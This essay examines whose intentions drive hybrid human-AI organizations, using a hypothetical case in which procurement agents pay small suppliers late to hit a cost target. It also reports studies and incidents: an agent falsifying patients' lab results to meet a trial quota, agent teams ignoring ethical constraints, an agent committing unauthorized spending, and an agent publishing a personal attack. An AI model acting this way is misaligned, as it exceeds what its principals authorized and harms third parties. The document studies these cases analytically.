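# Hybrid human-AI organizations and whose intentions they act on

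## Organizations in which AI agents hold roles

A hybrid organization is a team, firm or public agency in which people hold some of the roles and AI agents hold the others. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Developers build most current agents by giving a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, memory and access to other software. Banks, retailers and technology companies have begun to give agents work that employees used to do, including some of the decisions that determine what the organization does. People usually explain an organization's decisions by its intentions, saying, for example, that a bank meant to leave the mortgage market. When software has made many of the choices that led to such an outcome, it is less clear whose intention it was, or whether there was one.

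### From tool to role

A role is a standing position with a continuing task, access to data, some power to act and a place in the reporting line. It continues to exist when nobody is giving instructions. An employee who has a chatbot tidy up a letter, by contrast, is using a tool, because the employee picks the task, reads the result and sends the letter, and the software then has nothing left to do. The American bank BNY has moved partway toward giving AI agents roles. Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that BNY's chief executive describes a "digital employee", nicknamed Payment Pete, with a login, daily tasks and a human manager who trains it and reviews its work. At the Swiss bank UBS, agents can execute trades once a financial adviser has approved the transaction, so the adviser still makes that decision.

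Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the documentation for software that gives agents accounts in a company's directory, describes two ways for an agent to act. It can use a person's permissions and act as that user, or it can act under its own identity, with its own permissions, and have a mailbox and an entry in the organization chart. Using a person's permissions ties each action to a named person, while an agent with its own identity can run scheduled jobs in the background with no user involved.

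Microsoft's guidance on administering agents splits a human boss's usual work among three positions. An owner handles the agent's configuration and credentials. A sponsor is accountable for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. A manager sees the agent listed as a subordinate and can request access for it, but cannot modify or delete it. Only the sponsor is required for a new agent identity, so an agent can hold a role without a manager.

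Working teams face the same uncertainty. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent on more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Teams could give it the same access as a human colleague, and it filed bug reports and scheduled meetings unprompted. The researchers interviewed 17 people, one of whom compared the agent to an intern with nine people on the team telling it what to do. On one team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, even though fixing bugs isn't an executive's job. The sample is small and comes from one company, but it shows that teams can give an agent a colleague's access well before anyone has settled who directs it.

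Roles also differ in how much the AI decides. In the healthcare cases that *From Tool to Agent* (2026) examines, AI systems made suggestions, and clinicians made the final decisions and remained accountable for them. In finance, the system had authority over the decision and workers had to explain it to customers, which was awkward because they had to answer for decisions they had no power to make. In management, the system's output became the default directive for other people's work.

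A human buyer stays in the job because of a contract, a salary and perhaps some pride in the work. Liu (2026) argues in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that an agent's conduct depends instead on its prompts (written instructions), memory, tools and permissions. A reviewing agent, for example, reviews because these call for a review. Liu rejects both the view that agents are neutral tools and the view that they are like human teams. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that delegation and organizational rules can give a machine's output authority even when the system has no human understanding of its role.

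### Delegation and intention

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses "delegation" to mean the transfer of authority to carry out a task on someone's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define it as also transferring responsibility and accountability. The first definition is safer because it is disputed whether accountability can pass to software. Under either definition, delegation gives the agent discretion, because instructions in ordinary language leave gaps that the agent fills. The less detailed the objective, the more the agent has to work out the steps itself.

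An intention is a settled state that fixes a goal and guides planning and action towards it. This definition follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose 1987 planning theory identifies intentions by their functions. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists these functions. An intention requires the agent to find a way to reach the goal, and it rules out conflicting intentions. The agent also tracks whether its attempts are succeeding and distinguishes possible events from actual ones. It need not intend every side effect that it expects.

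On this functional reading, an AI agent can intend in a modest sense. A purchasing agent does most of what is on Bratman's list if it holds a cost target, drops offers that would breach a quality rule, checks its running total and tries another route when a supplier refuses. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) likewise defines AI agents by goal-directed action under limited external control and does not require human-like mental states. Intending in this sense does not require consciousness either. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats consciousness as a separate question and breaks agency down into seven capacities that come in degrees, including representation, planning and learning from feedback.

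Behaviour can be a misleading guide to such states, but one experiment has looked for them inside a model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a code-writing language model lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking words for palindromes. They found a trace of the next job, before the model had written any of it, in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text. Three tokens (word fragments) before the code for a job began, a readout from these heads matched that job at least partly more than 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the state from that point into a program in another programming language, it triggered the same job in different code, with an average success rate of about 87%. The state therefore preceded the action and specified the job but not the exact code.

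The goal also lasted while the model worked, but the evidence suggests that the model kept working it out afresh from the task description and the code written so far, rather than carrying it forward. When the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads took from the task description, the model switched to the other job about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues accept that this does not count as a goal on accounts that require a single state held throughout. They add that models of this size do not reliably keep to a goal when obstacles turn up. That gap matters because holding to a plan under difficulty is much of what makes an intention settled. Short coding jobs are also very different from running a purchasing desk for a year.

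Some philosophers would not accept even the modest, functional sense of intention. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, records Anandi Hattiangadi's view that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She argues that they reproduce patterns in linguistic data, and that behaving as if they had these mental states is no evidence that they do. The experiment on goal encoding partly answers her argument, because it found an internal state that drives the behaviour. It does not show that this state is psychological, so Hattiangadi could accept every measurement and keep her conclusion. The functional sense is therefore a working definition, useful for asking which states steer an organization.

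Another speaker at the symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, objected that an AI system's goals come from outside it. That is mostly true at present. As Chai and Railton describe it, people set the end and the system forms sub-goals and plans. But a goal that comes from someone else can still be one's own, since a human buyer also gets the cost target from somebody else and still intends to meet it.

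A group agent is an organized group that has its own goals and beliefs and acts on them. Whether any firm meets the formal conditions for this is disputed. An organization's locus of intention is where the states that determine its aims and actions lie, whether in its people, its procedures or its machines.

### The purchasing office

The board of a hypothetical manufacturer orders an 8% cut in supply costs without loss of quality. The head of purchasing plans to compare more suppliers, combine small orders and renegotiate the largest contracts. Ten buyers carry out the plan, each with a list of suppliers, a budget and the power to agree terms and schedule payments. Over the next two years, the firm replaces the buyers one by one with AI agents, which take over their lists, budgets and powers. When the last buyer leaves, the board, the target and the head of purchasing are still the same.

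With the new prices, the firm falls slightly short of its 8% target. The agents then find that paying small suppliers 60 days late meets it. The firm keeps its cash for longer and borrows less, and it counts the interest saved as a cut in supply costs. Quality does not suffer. Large suppliers would charge penalties or stop deliveries, so the agents pay them on time. No director chose late payment, and the head of purchasing's plan does not mention payment dates.

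Software already negotiates when some suppliers get paid. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that agents from the company Pactum handle Walmart's discussions with suppliers about payment terms and discounts. Neither source describes late payment.

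There is also some evidence that agents who each do part of a job can use methods that a single agent doing the whole job would have avoided. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to both single agents and teams of agents. For ten of the tasks, the team was a mock consultancy with roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern. On average, the teams served the business goal better but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded cases in which an agent had refused the work. Agents in the teams reasoned about narrow sub-problems and lost track of the constraints on the whole task. When some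 refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

The researchers designed these tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict, and the teams contained no people, so the size of the gap can't be used to predict what would happen in an ordinary firm. Some agent wrote each line of the final proposal, so it isn't quite true that nobody chose the means. But both arrangements used the same model, and organizing the work differently changed the means the agents proposed.

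The late payment is a means to the purchasing office's goal, because if a new rule blocked it, the agents would have to look for the missing saving elsewhere. The suppliers' shortage of cash is a side effect, since the office would change nothing if a bank covered the shortage. On Bratman's account, an agent can foresee such a shortage without intending it. Because the late payment is a means, the question of whose intention it expresses needs an answer.

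### Four answers

One answer is that the late payment expresses the intention of the board and the head of purchasing, who adopted the goal and left the details to whoever or whatever carried out the plan. Another is that the firm itself intends it, because its targets, procedures and records make it a group agent whose aims persist when its staff change. A sceptic replies that no one intends it, because a target, an accounting rule and a search for savings together produced it without anyone deciding on it. The remaining answer is that the intention belongs to the AI agents, which chose the means, and to the companies that made them, whose training shaped which means the agents would treat as acceptable.

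Suppose a small gasket maker cannot pay its workers because the firm's payment is two months late, and its owner wants to know whom to persuade. The answer depends on whose intention is behind the delay. If the intention lies with the people who set the plan, calling the head of purchasing makes sense, because persuading them would change what the office does. If it lies with the firm, persuading one manager may achieve little while the target and the accounting rule stay the same. If there is no intention behind the delay, there is no one to persuade, and the fault has to be found and repaired. If the intention lies with the agents and their makers, the owner may need to reach the company that trained the model, with which the gasket maker has no contract.

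Accountability depends only partly on intention. The firm owes its small suppliers the money whether or not anybody meant to hold it back. But intention affects how people judge the firm and which remedies they look for. They want an apology and a new policy if the firm withheld the money deliberately, and better checks if it did so by mistake.

The power to change course can lie with yet another person. The gasket maker will call the head of purchasing, who may agree at once that the payments should go out. But if the firm follows Microsoft's pattern and has made the head of purchasing only the agents' manager, that person cannot modify the agents withholding the payments and will have to find their owner or sponsor.

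## The view that the people who set the plans supply the intention

On this view, the late payments express the intention of the board and the head of purchasing, who left the choice of means to the agents. A director who tells an assistant to get her to Geneva by noon still intends the trip even if the assistant picks the airline. The view also has the advantage of not depending on whether software can intend anything, because any intentions the agents had would be details of a plan that people made.

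### Plans that leave the means open

Michael Bratman's planning theory gives this view its best support, because on his theory an intention does not have to include its means. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he describes a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan leads him to look for an airline ticket and pass over flights to Paris, and he has no reason to reconsider it without new information. He can wait to decide how to get from the airport to her house. Human plans are normally partial in this way, because people have limited time and knowledge and often do better to settle the details later.

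The board's order has the same features. Once the directors have adopted the 8% target, somebody has to find the savings, and proposals that would lower quality are ruled out. The order is still an intention even though it specifies almost no means of reaching the target.

Unlike Bratman, who fills in his own travel plan, the board relies on others to fill in its order. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, and it is hard to see how one person can settle what another does. Bratman allows for "special asymmetric cases" in which one person controls how another acts and can therefore intend that the other acts that way. An office of AI agents looks like a clearer case than an office of human buyers, who could refuse or resign. But the control has to cover how the agents act, and a head of purchasing who learns of the payment schedule from the accounts had little real authority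 (effective control) over it.

Software designers have also used Bratman's theory. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts how it became a foundation of the belief-desire-intention framework, which describes an AI agent by what it believes, what it wants and which course of action it has adopted. Anyone who holds that the planners supply the intention therefore can't use the theory to show that only people have intentions. They have to claim that any intentions the agents have are sub-plans within a human plan.

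### Building a firm's intention out of people's

A board consists of several people, so their intentions have to combine. Bratman explains a shared intention in a small group as a set of individual intentions that fit together. If two people share an intention to paint a house, each intends that they paint it, partly through the other's intention and through compatible plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, they do not yet share the intention if one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple. But people can share an intention for different reasons, as when legislators from rival parties pass a law together even though each finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

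This account doesn't work for a firm whose employees mostly don't know one another. According to Roth's (2023) review, Bratman's 2022 book *Shared and Institutional Agency* extends it with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of a social rule, a regular pattern of conduct that people also treat as a standard, criticizing those who depart from it. A social procedural rule is a social rule about how to settle questions, such as who decides and which decision prevails in a conflict. A core group, which Bratman calls the kernel, shares an intention to follow the rule. Others, the penumbra, go along with it for convenience or to avoid sanctions.

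The decisions these procedures produce can then be intentions of the institution. In Bratman's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, an organization called Medic Supply decides through its procedures to send medical supplies to a certain country. Because of the decision, people look for ways to send the supplies and don't pursue conflicting goals. An intention has the same effects in one person's planning, and for Bratman that is enough to make the decision an intention of Medic Supply.

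This construction supports the planners' side because everything in it comes from people. The manufacturer intends the 8% cut because its directors share a policy of abiding by the board's votes and other people act accordingly. If the ten buyers were in the penumbra, working for their pay, replacing them does not change the kernel.

It is less clear that the firm intends the late payments. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, sets out Bratman's conditions for a decision to count as the institution's own. The decision must be consistent with the institution's other decisions, unless an authorized rule resolves the conflict, and it must tend to shape later thought and action. The members must also not differ too much in their beliefs about the means and the relevant facts. The 8% target meets these conditions easily. The late payments do shape what happens later, since they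 reduce the firm's borrowing. But they conflict with the dates in the firm's contracts, and the head of purchasing may believe the whole saving came from better prices.

Brown also objects to the construction itself, arguing that Bratman has no good account of what an institution's evidence is. He needs one because he holds that an institution believes something only if it accepts it in a way that is closely tied to the evidence. If an institution's evidence includes everything that any member knows, then a university department has evidence of sexual harassment that only the harasser and the victim know about, even if its reporting system is excellent and neither has used it. If the evidence includes only what the institution's procedures admit, then an oil company can get rid of its evidence about climate change by refusing to consider it.

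She raises a similar problem about reasons. If two companies adopt the same green policy, one to help the environment and the other to attract customers, only the first deserves praise for helping the environment. Bratman can answer that a procedure sometimes produces a decision that includes its purpose, such as sending supplies in order to relieve suffering. Brown replies that the official purpose may not be the real one. An oil company might resolve to reduce its activity in a river delta for the sake of the birds, and make sure the birds benefit, only because green investors are watching. A company's record can also reveal its reason when its procedures don't specify one.

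Bratman accepts that an institution can intend something for no particular reason of its own. Medic Supply's staff may back the shipment because of promises to donors, legal requirements or human suffering, and the organization need not choose among these. Roth reports that Bratman counts this separation of intention from reasons as a merit of his account, because people often collaborate for incompatible reasons. Critics also say that an intention needs a background of other mental states, which institutions seem to lack. Bratman answers that the background exists but is spread across the participants.

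That answer gets weaker as AI agents replace the buyers. When ten people did the purchasing, they knew which suppliers were struggling and why a payment was going out late. Once the last of them has left, that information is in the agents' records, but perhaps no person knows it. The people who remain can still supply the background for the firm's intention to cut costs, but not for an intention to pay small suppliers late. Brown thinks philosophers should instead explore attributing plans to the institution directly. Someone who still thinks the planners supply the intention can make the smaller claim that particular people intended what the agents did, whatever the firm intended.

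### Workers who do not share the goal

Like many human employees, the agents may have no stake in the board's goal. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Scott Shapiro (2011) imagines that Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't care because he will be paid anyway. Baker evidently never intended for the two of them to paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, they have painted it together intentionally, because they followed a plan that Abel designed for them.

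On Shapiro's account, a large group shares a plan if somebody designed it for the members to follow and most of them accept it. They act together intentionally when they follow their parts and settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Authority makes this possible on a large scale because a person in charge can make the members' plans fit together by giving an order, while equals would have to bargain.

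Shapiro's view seems to describe an office of AI agents well, because it doesn't require them to want the 8% cut. In *Acting with AI*, which applies Bratman's theory to the law of compensation for harm, Yao (2026) denies that current AI systems can form the intentions that people have as a "we". Shapiro doesn't require such intentions, but he does require normative commitments and common knowledge, which Yao also denies that these systems have. For Shapiro, accepting a plan includes a commitment to let others do their parts. If software can't make commitments, the purchasing office no longer has a shared plan once most of its participants are AI agents.

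The defender can avoid this problem by treating the agents as equipment. The head of purchasing then uses software to carry out the board's plan, just as Abel could have used a paint sprayer, and it doesn't matter whether the software accepts the plan.

A harder problem is that Shapiro's workers have little to work out for themselves. He expects people who don't care about the goal to need detailed guidance, and Abel gave Baker and Charlie separate tasks. The purchasing agents got a target and wide powers, and they behaved quite unlike Baker. A buyer on a fixed salary might have reported that the new prices fell short and stopped there, but the agents kept looking for the rest of the saving. Shapiro says that where a shared plan doesn't cover something, participants may have to make their own sub-plans, which become part of the shared plan only if others accept them. By his standard, the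 late payments are not yet part of the plan that people at the firm share.

### The purchasing plan, level by level

The firm's purchasing plan is a hierarchy in which each level fills in what the level above left open, and the end at one level is a means at the level above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same structure in armies. Soldiers operate a mortar to destroy enemy guns, and the squad destroys the guns to help win the battle.

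| Level | What it aimed at | What it left open | Who or what filled it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | An 8% cut in supply costs without loss of quality | How to find the savings | Head of purchasing |
| Head of purchasing | More comparisons, combined orders, new terms in the largest contracts | Which suppliers to use and what to pay them | AI agents |
| AI agents, at first | Lower prices from particular suppliers | What to do if the prices fell short | AI agents |
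| AI agents, later | The rest of the saving, by paying small suppliers late | Nothing of substance | |

The head of purchasing's plan was about prices and orders, and the agents completed that part of it. When the result fell short of the board's target, they added late payment as a new way to meet the target, not as a detail the head had left open. They could do so because they had inherited the buyers' power to schedule payments. The people had therefore authorized the agents to decide when to pay, but none of them had considered paying late.

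In this arrangement, according to Yao, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". In one of Yao's cases, taken from the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, which he could not pay. In Yao's reading, the agent kept his objective but chose the means without consulting him. The late payments have the same structure.

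Late payments also fit a different description at each level. For the agents they are a means, but no director worked out how to pay late or rejected another option because it would interfere with paying late. Late payment therefore had none of the roles in the directors' planning that Bratman gives to an intention. At most, a director foresaw that pressure on costs would delay some payments to suppliers, which would make the delay a foreseen side effect of her order.

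Foresight can still make an action intentional. Shapiro notes that although neither Baker nor Charlie intends to contribute to painting the house, both contribute intentionally, because they know that following the plan will have that result. Similarly, a head of purchasing who knows about the late payments and keeps the office running as before is paying late intentionally, even without wanting to.

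### Tests for a means that no person chose

The defender needs a way to tell which of the agents' choices count as the planners' own. One proposal is to count any choice that serves the planners' end. The late payments pass this test, but so would forging the suppliers' invoices. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from a simulated workplace. An AI agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. It rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25, saying that the results looked like data entry errors. This met the quota but defeated the purpose of checking eligibility.

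It is also doubtful that the late payments serve the board's goal. If the directors wanted to pay less for supplies, paying late doesn't achieve that, because it amounts to borrowing from small suppliers without their consent. An accounting rule just makes the borrowing look like a lower supply cost.

A stricter proposal adds that the means must respect the planners' standing constraints, which excludes the forged invoices. If only the board's written order counts, the late payments meet this requirement, because the order's only constraint was quality, which did not suffer. But people don't repeat all their commitments every time they give an order, and Bratman's requirement of consistency covers the rest of their plans as well. The firm had agreed to pay by certain dates, and if that agreement counts as a constraint, the late payments violate it. Even so, a manager who knowingly ordered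 them would break the same agreement and would plainly intend to pay late. So breaking a constraint is some evidence, but not proof, that the planners did not intend the means.

The clinical trial comes from a set of 40 scenarios that Li and colleagues built to test whether agents would break explicit ethical, legal or safety constraints to reach a target. They ran 12 models, including several released in 2026, and the share of runs with violations ranged from 0% to 62.8% across models. Nine of the models broke constraints in at least a quarter of their runs. When the researchers asked afterwards, models often judged their own conduct unethical, so misunderstanding the constraints can't be the whole explanation.

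Each scenario had two versions, one ordering the agent to achieve the result and one only mentioning that a good result was important. If the order caused the violations, they should have become much rarer without it. Without the order, violations by the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 45% to 27.5% of runs. Violations by GPT-5.5 rose from 7 to 10 of 40 runs, though that difference is too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while Grok-4.20 had them in most of its runs. Both models had the same instructions, files and tools, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them.

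A defender could reply that two human buyers with the same orders would also behave differently. They would, but people don't usually conclude that the manager intended whatever the less scrupulous buyer did. The researchers built loopholes into some scenarios on purpose and don't offer their figures as estimates of how often agents break rules in real workplaces.

The remaining proposal is that a means counts as the planners' own if they would accept it on learning of it. This explains the assistant's choice of airline well. It also fits an example in Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, in which Jake and Sue agree to paint half a house each. Jake starts some way from where Sue expects, so their plans don't quite match, but they still paint the house together intentionally. Ludwig concludes that shared intentions need a margin for error. Paying a supplier on Friday instead of Thursday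 would fall within that margin, but paying 60 days late, and only when the supplier is too weak to object, probably would not.

For the late payments, the answer depends on whom one asks and when. The head of purchasing might stop them at once, while the directors might want to keep them. Directors who find out after the firm has met its target have a reason to approve that they lacked before. People also welcome things they never intended, such as a fall in the price of steel. Varshney connects intentional action in the age of AI tools with what the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing because they are doing it. The head of purchasing has no such knowledge of the late payments and has to look them up.

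Actually accepting something is different from being someone who would have accepted it. Suppose the head of purchasing reads the payment report and could have the schedule changed, but leaves it alone because the target depends on it. From then on, the head has adopted late payment as a means of meeting the target. Before that, the planners intended the saving and authorized a search for it, but saying that they intended the late payments would claim too much. The owner of the gasket company therefore has a good reason to call even if the head of purchasing knew nothing about the delay, because if the head leaves the schedule alone after the call, the head will do so knowing its effect.

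### When choosing the means amounts to choosing the end

So far the agents have only chosen means. Yao proposes that an agent has replaced the objective itself if no recorded chain of steps connects its action to the person's goal, or if it pursues a new final aim that it never presented to the person. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to find bugs, propose fixes and blog. Yao treats writing the attack as a departure from that assignment, even though the assignment included blogging.

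An agent can also change the goal by interpreting it, even if every step still serves that goal. Somebody has to decide what "without loss of quality" means in practice, and an agent that accepts a slightly thinner gasket has partly decided what the board's goal is. Human employees do this too. Rules and aims can't cover every case, so institutions often give people in a role discretion to adjust them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes an institution's ends in what they may adjust.

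An agent that buys the cheaper of two identical bolts chooses only a means, because the board's order is enough to determine which one to buy. But the order left open how much the survival of small suppliers should count against the last part of the saving. The agents gave it no weight when they paid those suppliers late. That was a choice about ends, even though it arose while they were looking for a means. A human buyer might have made the same choice, but it would have affected one list of suppliers, and another buyer might have chosen differently. If all ten agents run on the same model, they are likely to make the same choice, and it becomes the firm's policy without a vote.

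The board could learn something about the agents' goal if steel became cheaper and the firm could reach 8% without paying late. If the agents then went back to paying on time, they were working towards the board's target. If they kept paying late to save more, they were working towards the lowest possible cost, which the board never ordered.

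## The view that the organization itself intends

If the people at the manufacturer intended the saving but not the late payments, the firm itself may still have intended both. People say that a bank wants to leave the mortgage market even when half its managers would rather stay. Many would call this shorthand for what the people in charge want. Some philosophers think it can be literally true, because a firm's goals and beliefs can exist in its procedures and records. If they are right, a firm can keep an intention after software has taken over most of its jobs.

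### What makes a firm an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this view in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, which sets three conditions for being an agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates them with a cup of tea. An agent has states that represent how things are (List believes there is tea in the kitchen), states that motivate it (he wants some), and a capacity to act on both (he goes and gets it). The conditions don't include having a brain or being conscious, and the manufacturer seems to meet them. Its ledgers represent what it owes and to whom, its targets give it something to pursue, and it orders, pays and borrows accordingly.

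List argues that this is more than a metaphor by looking at how social scientists explain collective behaviour. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents that maximize profit, and some international relations theorists also treat states as rational agents. If social scientists can't explain a collective's behaviour without ascribing goals and beliefs to it, they are provisionally justified in thinking it really has them. Physicists have the same kind of justification for believing in electromagnetic fields. The argument covers only groups whose behaviour can't be explained without this ascription. It excludes pedestrians on a street and even workers on strike, who act together but in List's view remain separate agents.

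### A decision that every director opposes

List and Pettit's main argument is that a firm's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members. If they never did, there would be little reason to say the firm has attitudes of its own. The manufacturer's three directors never voted on late payment, but suppose they had. They agree that the firm should pay small suppliers late if, and only if, the law allows it, it saves enough to reach the target, and the suppliers will keep delivering. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions.

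| | The law allows it | It saves enough | Deliveries continue | Pay late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent, because the board accepts all three conditions but rejects what follows from them. One way to avoid this is the premise-based procedure, in which the board votes only on the conditions and accepts whatever they imply. The firm then decides to pay late, although every director thinks it shouldn't. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) describes a case with this structure, which comes from Pettit.

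Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, when the questions are logically connected, no method of combining people's judgments can do all of the following: accept any consistent views the members might hold, produce complete and consistent views for the group, give every member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' views on that question.

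A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It could demand larger majorities. With four questions, requiring a majority of more than three-quarters on each guarantees consistency, and on a board of three that means unanimity. These directors would then agree not to pay late but would have no common view on any of the three conditions. List and Pettit reject this solution because a group would too often have no view at all. They prefer to give up the last requirement, so that the group's answer to one question can depend on its answers to others. Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that avows purposes has to impose reason at the group level in some such way.

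Moen doubts that the directors would let the procedure produce a result they oppose. Director A, who doubts only that late payment is lawful, could also vote that it saves too little. Together with B's sincere vote, this blocks the decision. The firm then does what the directors wanted, but two of the three think its official belief about the saving is false. Moen concludes that anyone who treats the firm as an agent will misunderstand what happened. This objection is good where members can foresee the result of a vote and care about it, but it has less force where different people settle the premises at different times and nobody puts them together.

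The purchasing office is closer to that situation, since its agents don't vote. The board decided that the firm must reach 8%. Somebody in finance decided that interest saved counts as a cut in supply costs, and somebody else gave the buyers the power to schedule payments. All of them could sincerely oppose late payment. Unlike the directors' three conditions, their decisions don't imply the outcome. They only made late payment possible and rewarding, so we would need further evidence to show that the firm settled on it.

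### When a decision counts as the firm's

Peter French, another philosopher who holds that corporations can have intentions, gives a way to tell a corporation's decisions from acts that are only an employee's. He argues that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is an organization chart of posts and levels of authority. The other is a set of rules, usually part of corporate policy, for recognizing a decision as the corporation's own. A clerk who loses an invoice delays a payment without the firm deciding anything. The firm has decided to pay late if the officer with authority over payments delays the payment under a policy for managing cash.

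The agents' payment schedule passes the first part of this test, because the agents hold posts with the power to schedule payments. Whether it passes the second part depends on the firm's policy. If the policy is for buyers to use payment dates to manage cash, the agents have carried it out. If the policy is to pay on the contract date, the agents have broken it, and the late payments look more like an employee's misconduct.

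One objection to French is that real decisions often bypass the organizational chart. If only the official structure counts, a firm can never intend anything that its written policy forbids, so it could disown an intention by forbidding the act in writing. It seems better to count the rules that the firm actually follows, but this requires some way to distinguish a policy from a habit that nobody has got round to changing.

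### Groups as AI systems

It doesn't obviously matter to French's account whether people or machines fill the posts on his chart. List describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. He relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, so the same kind of state could exist in a brain, a computer or a committee. List expects the boundaries between these kinds of hardware to blur, partly through "technologically augmented social systems".

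A hybrid organization is such a system. If List is right, replacing a human buyer with software changes some of the firm's hardware but not necessarily what the firm believes or wants. The firm still contains other agents, as it did when people held the posts, so an intention to pay late could belong to the software, the firm or both.

List points out that people make up a group agent, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on. This matters because he and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, meaning that the attitudes can't change unless something about those contributions does. Suppose that a software update makes the purchasing agents stricter about contract dates and the firm starts paying on time. Its conduct has changed, but none of its people has thought or done anything different. If its aims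 have changed too, then either the AI agents are among the firm's members, which is a separate question, or the firm's attitudes no longer depend on its members alone.

### Evidence that the firm intends to pay late

List and Pettit's conditions can establish that the firm is an agent, but not which means it intends. The firm intends late payment only if late payment functions as an intention in the firm's own planning, outside the AI agents' prompts and memory.

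A written policy of paying small suppliers after 60 days, regardless of the contract terms, would be nearly conclusive evidence that the firm itself intends to pay them late. The rule that counts saved interest as a lower supply cost is weaker evidence, because finance may have adopted it for some other purpose before anyone paid late. It would become stronger evidence if an internal audit showed that the rule was encouraging late payment and the firm kept it.

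Records are stronger evidence of what the firm intends when other departments rely on them. If only the agents use a list of suppliers too small to object, the list is evidence about the agents but offers little about the firm. If the treasury has arranged a smaller credit line because it expects small suppliers to wait 60 days, however, the firm has built another plan on late payment, much as Bratman looked for flights once he had decided to visit his sister. A fall in borrowing alone would not show this, because a firm that holds on to its cash borrows less whether or not anyone planned it.

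How the firm handles departures from the schedule is probably the best evidence. Suppose one agent starts paying on the contract date. If the monthly finance report flags its payments as early, and a standing procedure moves them back to 60 days, then the firm is holding itself to late payment. If only the other agents would have reacted, late payment looks like their goal. The firm's response to complaints is also evidence. Suppose the accounts department pays the gasket maker as soon as its owner calls and then corrects the schedule for everyone. Then the firm's aim is to pay on time, and the agents had departed from it. If accounts pays the gasket maker but leaves the schedule alone, every supplier who hasn't complained goes on waiting. When that happens month after month, the firm's policy starts to look like late payment with exceptions for suppliers who complain.

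So far, the purchasing office offers clear evidence that the firm intends the 8% saving. The evidence that the firm intends to pay late is thin, because the accounting rule and the lower borrowing could both have come about even if nobody outside the purchasing office planned on late payment.

### Only coordinated individuals?

In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) denies that firms have intentions. In her view, there are only individuals who have aligned their intentions with one another. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who contrasts early humans hunting an antelope together with chimpanzees hunting monkeys. The humans shared a goal and knew one another's roles, while each chimpanzee wanted the catch for itself. As human groups grew, people who had never met could coordinate through conventions that everyone knew. Spiegel argues that facts about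 individuals explain all of this and that "group agent" is a convenient abbreviation.

Spiegel accepts that it is often simpler to talk about the group, but she doesn't think this shows that a group agent exists. Physicists describe a gas by a few general laws because following every particle would be too complicated, yet those laws reduce to the mechanics of the particles. But physicists who explained temperature by the motion of particles did not conclude that gases have no temperature. Someone can likewise object to Spiegel's view by accepting that everything the firm does consists of acts by people and machines and still holding that the firm has a goal. Even List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations, so he and Spiegel could agree on every event in the purchasing office and still disagree about whether the firm intended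 anything.

Their disagreement is then about whether explanations can do without the firm's goals. Spiegel expects research with AI to make it easier to describe group behaviour in terms of individuals. AI agents may also help her case because they can leave logs of a kind that human buyers never did. If the logs explained every late payment, there would be less need to mention the firm's goals. But the logs of these particular agents wouldn't show whether payments would still go out late if the firm used different ones.

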